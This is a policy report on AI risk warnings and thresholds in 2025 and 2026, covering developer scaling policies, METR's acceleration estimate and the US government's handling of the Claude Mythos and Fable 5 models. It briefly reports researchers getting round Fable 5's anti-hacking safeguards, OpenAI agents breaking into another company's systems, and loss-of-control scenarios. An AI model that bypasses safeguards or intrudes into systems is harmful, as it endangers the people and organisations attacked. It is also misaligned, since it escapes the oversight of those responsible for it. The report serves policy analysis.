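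Company forecasts with firmer dates can soon be checked. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, notes that some of Anthropic's statements seem to give the prediction a probability above 50 percent, while others are less clear. Redwood expected the prediction to prove clearly wrong by mid-2027. If it does, a critic could fairly hold Anthropic to its date, though the size of the error would depend on the probability Anthropic had meant.

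Krishnan's reaction is the best sign so far that revising an AI date can make government officials trust forecasters less. But it is only one case, and he had come to the White House from a venture capital firm that opposed heavy regulation of AI. Research on false alarms is mixed on how long such a loss of trust lasts. In July 2026, eight months after Krishnan's complaint, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety, so the revised date had not stopped officials from considering the subject.

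### A plan for 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time proposing a response. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it by ten years.

The plan would slow research without stopping it. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually. Companies would disclose almost everything except the trained models themselves, so that outsiders could check their work. The extra decade would leave time to solve safety problems and to keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

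Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", meaning testing a policy by working out in detail how it would operate. This is a better use of a detailed story than predicting a year, because finding a gap in the plan is useful even if the events never happen. The first scenario had already revealed such a gap. Lifland says its authors tried to write an ending in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but could not find a realistic way for governments to provide that time.

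*AI 2040* recommends a response to the danger, which *AI 2027* did not, and it proposes far more than either 2023 statement did. In August the group added tentative proposals for US regulation that would not have to wait for an agreement with China.

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He gave about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). His warning had a date, a probability, a mechanism and a published plan, which made it far more complete than the warnings in the open letters.

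The hearing counts as attention, but Coxon's post and the summer's hacking incidents are at least as likely as either scenario to have prompted it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted the plan. Kokotajlo told Axios in July that it was still good to recommend what would actually help, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

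## Do thresholds set in advance lead to action?

Kokotajlo's forecasts and plan still left governments to decide whether to act, at a time when they had reasons to wait. With a threshold, governments make that decision earlier, at a calmer time. A threshold needs a measure, a level and a stated response. It also needs a body responsible for carrying out that response, with money or legal authority ready beforehand.

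AI policy researchers call a commitment to act when a preset threshold is crossed an "if-then commitment". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such commitments are attractive because nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive.

### Floods, famine and an asteroid

Red Cross and Red Crescent societies now release some disaster aid as soon as a forecast is bad enough. A national society writes a protocol that names the forecast, the level that triggers aid and the steps staff will take. The international federation approves the protocol and sets money aside, so nobody has to launch an appeal when the forecast arrives. In an early trial, before the Brahmaputra flooded in 2017, the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave about 1,000 poor households 5,000 taka each, or roughly $60. Clemens Gros of the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate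 Centre and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that got nothing. The recipients ate better during and after the flood and were less likely to take on high-interest debt.

Planners accept that staff will sometimes hand out money when no flood follows. Such a false alarm does little harm, since $60 still helps a poor family that isn't flooded. Planners can also compare past forecasts with past floods, so they know roughly how often a trigger will be wrong.

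The thresholds for famine are just as exact. At least one household in five must face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of children must be acutely malnourished, and hunger must be killing more than two people in 10,000 each day. In the second half of 2010, analysts funded by the United Nations and the United States began warning of a crisis in Somalia. By spring 2011 they warned that famine was possible if the rains failed again, but donors sent little aid. The UN declared famine in two southern areas on 20 July 2011, and aid increased sharply only after that. About 260,000 people died in the crisis, roughly half of them before the declaration.

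The 2011 declaration of famine in Somalia did lead to action, but far too late. A declaration depends partly on how many people have already died, and nobody had committed to act at an earlier level of warning. Even a declaration doesn't oblige any government to pay. The Islamist group al-Shabaab, which controlled much of the south, had also banned several aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism law made others afraid to work there. When similar warnings came in 2017, donors remembered 2011 and sent money without waiting for a declaration, and Somalia escaped famine.

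In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across. Space agencies had already agreed on thresholds for action. The International Asteroid Warning Network notifies governments when an object more than 10 metres across has a chance of impact above 1 percent. If the object is also larger than 50 metres, a second group of agencies starts to study possible space missions. Planning on the ground for measures such as evacuations should begin at 10 percent.

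The probability of impact passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the network sent its notification on the 29th. Astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week as new observations narrowed the orbit. If the probabilities are sound, most notifications at 1 percent will be for asteroids that miss Earth, so the agencies were sensible to choose a first response that required very few resources.

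| Part of the threshold | Flood aid, Bangladesh | Famine, Somalia | Asteroid 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Flood forecast | Hunger, malnutrition, deaths | Probability of impact |
| Level | Set in the protocol | Three fixed rates | 1 percent, then 10 percent |
| Responsible body | Red Crescent | UN and partner analysts | Warning network |
| Response | Cash to households | None agreed | Notification, then planning |
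| Money or authority | Ready beforehand | Donors decided afterwards | Existing staff and telescopes |

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Most thresholds for AI are voluntary and set by the developers themselves. Anthropic published the first set in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI. In the original policy, Anthropic matched levels of dangerous capability with safeguards and committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

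A model would cross one threshold if it gave people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical or biological weapons. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that the policy required at that level, known as ASL-3. The company had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed it.

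Anthropic's response in this case was close to what it had promised. It added filters to block dangerous answers about weapons and tightened security around the model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Because Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to respond, it also avoided a long argument over whether the model was dangerous enough to require these measures.

But Anthropic changed its promise shortly before having to keep it. Anthropic lists a new version of the policy that took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. That version narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic also had to give up fairly little, since the filters covered a small range of questions and it could go on selling the model.

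### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version dropped the promise to pause and turned several of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights.

Anthropic's argument was about competition. A later version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

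Williams and Freund describe a second argument, about a problem facing any developer that sets its own thresholds. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher level, because reaching it would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. A stricter promise could therefore make the company's warnings less reliable.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company would have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. It also no longer committed Anthropic to publishing an affirmative case.

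Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without similar ones. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves promises in place that it won't keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, every three to six months.

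Still, a pause would have alarmed people outside the company in a way that a critical paragraph in a Risk Report cannot. Williams and Freund accept this, and note that a pause might have pushed governments to deal with the competition Anthropic complained about. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and gave up stronger measures it had not yet paid for.

### How to tell whether progress has doubled

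The remaining threshold for automated research has an unusually precise definition. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

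"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. A year at twice that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in May that Anthropic's first report on automated research, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a staff survey that had too few respondents and asked overly coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly.

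In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

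METR then made its own measurement. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a combined score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

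We can't tell from these figures whether the models have crossed a threshold of exactly 2. The answer also depends on how the policy is worded. Anthropic's rule requires only that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. A stricter rule could count only AI's share. If AI caused 80 percent of an extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the rate to roughly 1.7, which would fall short under that rule.

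Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met its threshold. A few days earlier, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models.

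Cotra's reasoning also suggests that this threshold comes late. Suppose that computing power keeps growing threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example. To reach the 81-fold yearly gain that counts as doubled progress, algorithms must then improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years' usual progress in one. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise ninefold, the square of three. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so the true figure may be higher. Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. So by the time overall progress has doubled, researchers may already be working ten times as fast, and little lead time may remain.

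An earlier threshold that triggers a lighter response would help, just as the asteroid network acts at a 1 percent chance of impact and again at 10 percent. Anthropic accepts in its policy that such thresholds may be sensible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, covering dangers including loss of control.

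### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

METR could publish its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and to describe what kind of evidence was missing.

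The redactions affect both halves of the threshold. Cotra notes that they cover METR's reasons for thinking that automation is now the main cause of the faster progress. The speed of progress is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change of pace, a reading that only the internal models rule out.

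With the asteroid, by contrast, NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian group each calculated the odds from the same public observations. If one of them had delayed or skewed its estimate, the others would have noticed. A developer that keeps its evidence private decides when the public learns that it has crossed a threshold, and the public has no way to object. A classified measure, like the US government's benchmark for AI hacking ability, has the same drawback.

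Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would increase the danger. An inspector with full access can partly make up for the secrecy, as an auditor does for shareholders. METR's work shows the benefit, because without it the public would have had only "not yet by a factor of 2". METR took no payment, but it worked at Anthropic's invitation. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

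### What Anthropic did at the line

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy has the company pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. Anthropic also promises to publish the results, with at least one outside review. None of these measures requires the company to slow down, and most are long programmes, some already under way, so it is hard to tell from outside whether crossing the threshold changed anything.

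Yet Anthropic did slow down a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed training a new model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training the next generation, so it put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

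Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during those 14 days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's estimated pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as eleven weeks did at the old rate. But even if Anthropic made no progress for those six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 87 weeks did before.

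Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but this promise doesn't specify what would be measured or what level would trigger the stop.

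The delay shows that a developer can hold back more than it promised to. It is unclear whether the threshold influenced the decision. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and in November Anthropic was under pressure from critics and about to sell shares to the public.

### OpenAI's "critical" level

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as "high" or "critical" in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model has critical hacking ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

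In August 2026 the company said that it could not rule out critical cyber capability. It temporarily halted some development that year, which was roughly the kind of response it had described. But its promise applied only to a model that had reached the critical level, and a company that "cannot rule out" that level can still argue that no model has reached it. Anthropic faced the same kind of doubt in May 2025 and treated it as enough reason to act. A developer that doesn't decide in advance how to handle such doubt will have to decide when it already has a valuable model at stake.

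OpenAI has also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which tested models against the framework. Other staff can run the tests, but someone must still be responsible for announcing that a model has reached a threshold, and making that announcement will be harder for a person who also has to get the model released.

| Threshold | Response promised | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, May 2025 | Filters and stronger security | Added both, after narrowing the security standard |
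| Anthropic, safeguards not ready in time | Pause | Removed the promise in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, faster AI research, November 2026 | Security research, monitoring, tests, reviewed reports | Declared the threshold met; also announced a six-week delay and a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI, critical hacking ability, August 2026 | Halt until safeguards are adequate | Said it could not rule the ability out; halted some development during the year and resumed |

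### A threshold that needs no proof of danger

The European Union's AI Act avoids arguments about danger by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. A general-purpose model counts as a possible source of "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces, needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold.

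The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers who follow the code must also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass it.

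This threshold has all the features it needs to work. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, which gives more lead time than any test of a finished model. No one at the company has to admit that its product is dangerous. The duties are moderate and do not forbid anyone to release a model, so legislators could agree to impose them without waiting for proof.

A threshold based on computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations this year using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. Both later models would be just as capable but fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the figure or designate a smaller model on other grounds, but then it has to argue about capabilities after all. With faster automated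 research, the figure would go out of date sooner.

### Disputed lines and moving ones

People can still argue about where a threshold lies and whether anyone has crossed it, even though thresholds are supposed to settle such arguments in advance. Mengesha cites experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to give too little, so giving seemed pointless.

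Mengesha and colleagues write that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. A company that stops at its own threshold cannot count on its rivals to stop at theirs.

The more damaging objection is that a threshold does little to bind a company that can revise it when its models get close. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in one of them it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Some revision is necessary, because nobody in 2023 knew how to test a model's contribution to research, and a company that could never correct its rules would end up following bad ones. Williams and Freund count Anthropic's willingness to revise as a strength. But the changes of May 2025 and February 2026 made the future response easier, and Anthropic made them as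 its models were getting closer to the thresholds.

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer enforce the threshold. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published and to explain any important change. But the developer still writes the framework, and Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce. The EU's numerical threshold is harder for a developer to change, because it has to persuade the Commission.

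### Preparing without a trigger

Mengesha and colleagues think governments rely too much on predicting particular dangers. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away. The group instead proposes capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. A government collects very different scenarios, works out which abilities it would need in each, and acquires those that are useful in many.

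They tried the method on four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the outcome, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. They also listed 65 government abilities, such as containing a model that is already in use, and rated 13 of them on whether a competent government could improvise the ability in time and whether the response would fail without it.

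In their judgement, governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 were indispensable, so a government might fail without any one of them. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. A government could therefore start by deciding which agency would lead in each kind of crisis, which takes few resources and does not require agreement on how likely the crisis is.

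The trial was small, with at most two ratings for each ability. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves and do not hold strongly to the results. Their more general point still holds. When a developer crosses a threshold, only the developer has to act, and laws on incident reporting depend on some official knowing what to do with the report. In Somalia, too, analysts could measure the hunger exactly, but nobody had prepared a response.

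A government that makes general preparations still needs a threshold. Naming a lead agency costs little, but keeping specialists and emergency powers ready for years costs much more. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which abilities a government should hold, but not when it should pay for the ones it would need only in a crisis.

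## Why did the US government act on AI hacking ability in 2026?

In spring 2026 the US government had no agreed threshold for AI hacking ability and no plan for a model that seemed too dangerous to release. Yet within ten weeks of one developer's warning, officials had called in the heads of the largest banks, set up a review of new models and forced two models offline, a faster response than any open letter or scenario had prompted.

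### The April warning and the bank meeting

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Automated tools had run another faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic described these flaws only after the developers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that did not reveal the flaw but would let Anthropic prove later that it had known about it.

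As part of the announcement, Anthropic gave the model to Amazon, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies, and to more than 40 further organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs the same day. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government. Every bank they summoned was large enough to threaten the wider financial system if it failed. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday.

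The officials worked out for themselves what the warning meant for finance. None of Anthropic's examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

### One order shelved, another signed

President Trump's administration spent its first year removing AI safety rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes how Mythos changed its approach. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, and the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models.

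Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that under the draft, developers could volunteer their models for testing for 90 days before release, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified evaluations. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, telling reporters, "I really thought that could have been a blocker" (Seddiq 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*).

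Three technology billionaires had lobbied Trump against the draft executive order: his former AI adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Sacks expected the voluntary review to work like a licence and feared that a later president would make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both favoured the draft. Sacks's reported objections were about delay and government power, and did not depend on whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said it could.

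On 2 June Trump signed a lighter version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also created a Treasury clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence.

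### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five more companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

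Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, with no explanation beyond a "national security threat".

The Commerce Department's formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone that night.

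Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that such a narrow failure should not lead the government to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. However, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by law.

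The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude. One official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company knew someone might get around the model's safeguards and released it anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. The filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

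### Is the review a licence?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, notes that the administration gave a "green light" for the general launch in July.

On 4 August the White House showed leading companies the framework that the June order required. The order set the framework's deadline before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, so that incident does not explain why the framework exists. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

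Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models (those whose weights are not public) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either the abilities or the risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

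The Center for American Progress considers the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often opposes Trump, but an administration official also told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. There is also a case that the arrangement is voluntary, because the order rules out compulsory licensing and the legal basis for punishing a company that refuses is weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the export laws for publicly available AI systems.

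The critics are mostly right about how the system works, but the word "licence" suggests more clarity and protection than companies get. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the conditions and appeal against a refusal, whereas a company that was not part of the talks on the August framework may not even know whether its model is covered. On the four levels of action, the framework is a voluntary limit backed by the threat of a binding one. The June directive was binding, but it applied to one company and lasted 18 days.

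Few experts had expected a government to go this far so soon. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that closed on 10 June, two days before the directive. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

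The directive did not count under the survey's rules because it arrived after Fable 5 was already public. GPT-5.6 is a closer case, since the government intervened before the general release, but it made a request and OpenAI agreed. Some who expected a later date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release, and that companies' own restraint would make a ban unnecessary. The events of June fit both arguments better than they fit a formal ban.

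### How specific were the warnings?

The table scores the April announcement and two messages from June: Amazon's finding, as Anthropic and outside experts have described it, and the government's letter to Anthropic.

| Part | Anthropic's announcement, April | Amazon's finding, June | Government's letter, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Strong: attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws, with examples | Partial: a way round one model's safeguards, but no attack | Absent |
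| Timing | Weak: it will "not be long" before others have such models | Strong: possible already, since Fable 5 was public | Absent |
| Likelihood | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Who is exposed | Strong: users of every major operating system and browser | Weak: no particular victim | Absent |
| What to do | Strong: find and repair flaws, with the model's help | Unclear: Jassy's exact request is not public | Strong: get approval before giving any foreigner access |

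The April announcement resembles the hypothetical notice about a power grid flaw. It contained no forecast of an attack, but companies could start acting on it the same afternoon.

How far the government went did not depend on how specific the warning was. The April warning was more specific than the June one, but it led to a meeting and a voluntary review, while the binding order followed the June warning. The government's letter was vague, and it got a result only because Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed it, could threaten criminal penalties.

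### What explains the response?

The best explanation for the government's action in April is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had demonstrated its hacking ability. The administration disliked AI regulation and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" weeks earlier. Officials therefore had good reason to dismiss the company's warning as marketing, but they did not have to take its word, because dozens of organisations had the model and could try it on their own software. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it "a step up over previous frontier models".

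Anthropic's announcement also mentioned hospitals, schools and power grids, so AI's hacking ability alone does not explain why the banks came first. But banks have powerful regulators who already examine their defences and make them hold capital against the cost of cyberattacks. Some people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. Bessent went on to lead much of the response to Mythos, which may be why Jassy's call in June reached the Treasury.

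In June, trust in the source of the warning mattered more. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the government took its warning seriously. That made the warning more believable than the same claim from a rival. Some security officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. News reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. Anthropic says it quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked.

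That quarrel also gave officials a ready response, because the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecom company. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. This would explain why the directive applied only to foreigners, even though an American could get round the safeguards just as easily. The models went offline for everyone because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The directive fitted the warning poorly, which suggests that officials chose it because it was already available.

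Politics probably made the response harsher. An official told Axios, "They screwed us," referring to Anthropic, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to end the dispute. Jassy had warned about every company's models, yet only Anthropic faced controls. The government had also given OpenAI less scrutiny than Anthropic when it let OpenAI widen access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain. A White House official denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part.

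The treatment of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that politics does not fully explain the government's actions. OpenAI was on much better terms with Trump than Anthropic was, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside him at the G7 summit that month, yet OpenAI still had to limit its launch. However, the government made a request of OpenAI and gave its approval in less than two weeks, while it gave Anthropic an order with a deadline of minutes.

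### Were the warnings accurate?

On 11 June, the day before the directive, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published a review of the public evidence titled *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding flaws in software from writing the code that exploits them, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together.

Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos.

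The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, so an older model might have found many of the same ones for the same money. When Mythos examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

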